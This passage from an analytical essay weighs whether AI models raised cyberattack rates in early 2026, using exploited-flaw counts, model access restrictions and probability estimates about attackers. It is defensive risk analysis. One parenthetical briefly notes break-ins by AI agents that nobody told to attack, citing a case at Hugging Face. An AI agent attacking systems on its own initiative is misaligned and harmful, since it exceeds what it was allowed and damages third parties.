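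Restrictions on the best models could explain the figures for early 2026 almost by themselves. Project Glasswing began in April, and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI began in May, so the strongest tools for finding flaws were in use for only part of the six months VulnCheck covered, and mostly by defenders. If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, criminals would first have had a model comparable to Mythos Preview sometime between August and November. The jump in zero-days in August would fit that timing, but one month of data is too little to support a conclusion.

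The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* (2026) reports that prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled in 2026. In one case, an intruder used a victim's cloud account to run AI models and then tried to get more computing power. Criminals evidently want more access to AI than they can get cheaply, though they may want it as much for writing scam emails as for building exploits.

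Rejetto is an example of delay, and VulnCheck expects to add more exploited flaws to its figures for recent periods as evidence comes in. A fair test would be to count the known attacks on flaws published in early 2026 once those flaws are a year old, and compare that with the number for flaws from early 2025 at the same age. It would still miss attacks that nobody ever discovers. (The PHP flaws of October came too late for any of these counts. Break-ins by agents that nobody had told to attack, such as the one at Hugging Face, may not appear in a count of exploited flaws at all.)

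These explanations can all be partly true. The calm may last if defenders are winning, but it may already be ending if criminals were only waiting for better models.

### Taking comfort from the lack of AI attacks

Garrity thinks the effect of AI so far has been "real but modest", which is a fair description of early 2026. But concluding from it that AI agents pose little risk repeats the argument from a clean record, this time about attackers with AI. It depends on the same premises: that these attackers had capable models, that new kinds of attack paid better than what they were already doing, that the attackers were willing to carry them out, and that somebody would have noticed and recorded any such attacks by now.

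We can repeat the earlier calculation with invented numbers. Suppose AI makes neglected weaknesses much easier to exploit. A large rise in attacks would show up by the middle of 2026 only if all four premises held. We might give them probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.95 and 0.4, which multiply to about 0.06. Someone who was initially 50% confident that AI has this large effect should still be about 49% confident after seeing no large rise.

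The same observation would be stronger evidence at the end of 2027, because criminals will probably have had good models for some time by then, and investigators will have had longer to find the attacks. If the four probabilities were then 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.8, and there was still no large rise, the belief should fall from 50% to about 31%.

People who expect a wave of AI attacks can explain any quiet period by saying that the attacks are late or hidden, so they should say in advance how large a rise they expect and by when. The use of an AI-written script in a single attack doesn't show that AI caused the attack, as the attacks on water systems illustrate.

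Even a reliable record of what attackers did with the models of early 2026 would put an upper bound on the risk from later models only if the same obstacles still applied. If attacks were limited because models could exploit only a minority of the flaws they were given, a better model could remove that obstacle. It would still have to find another flaw if victims had already installed the patch.
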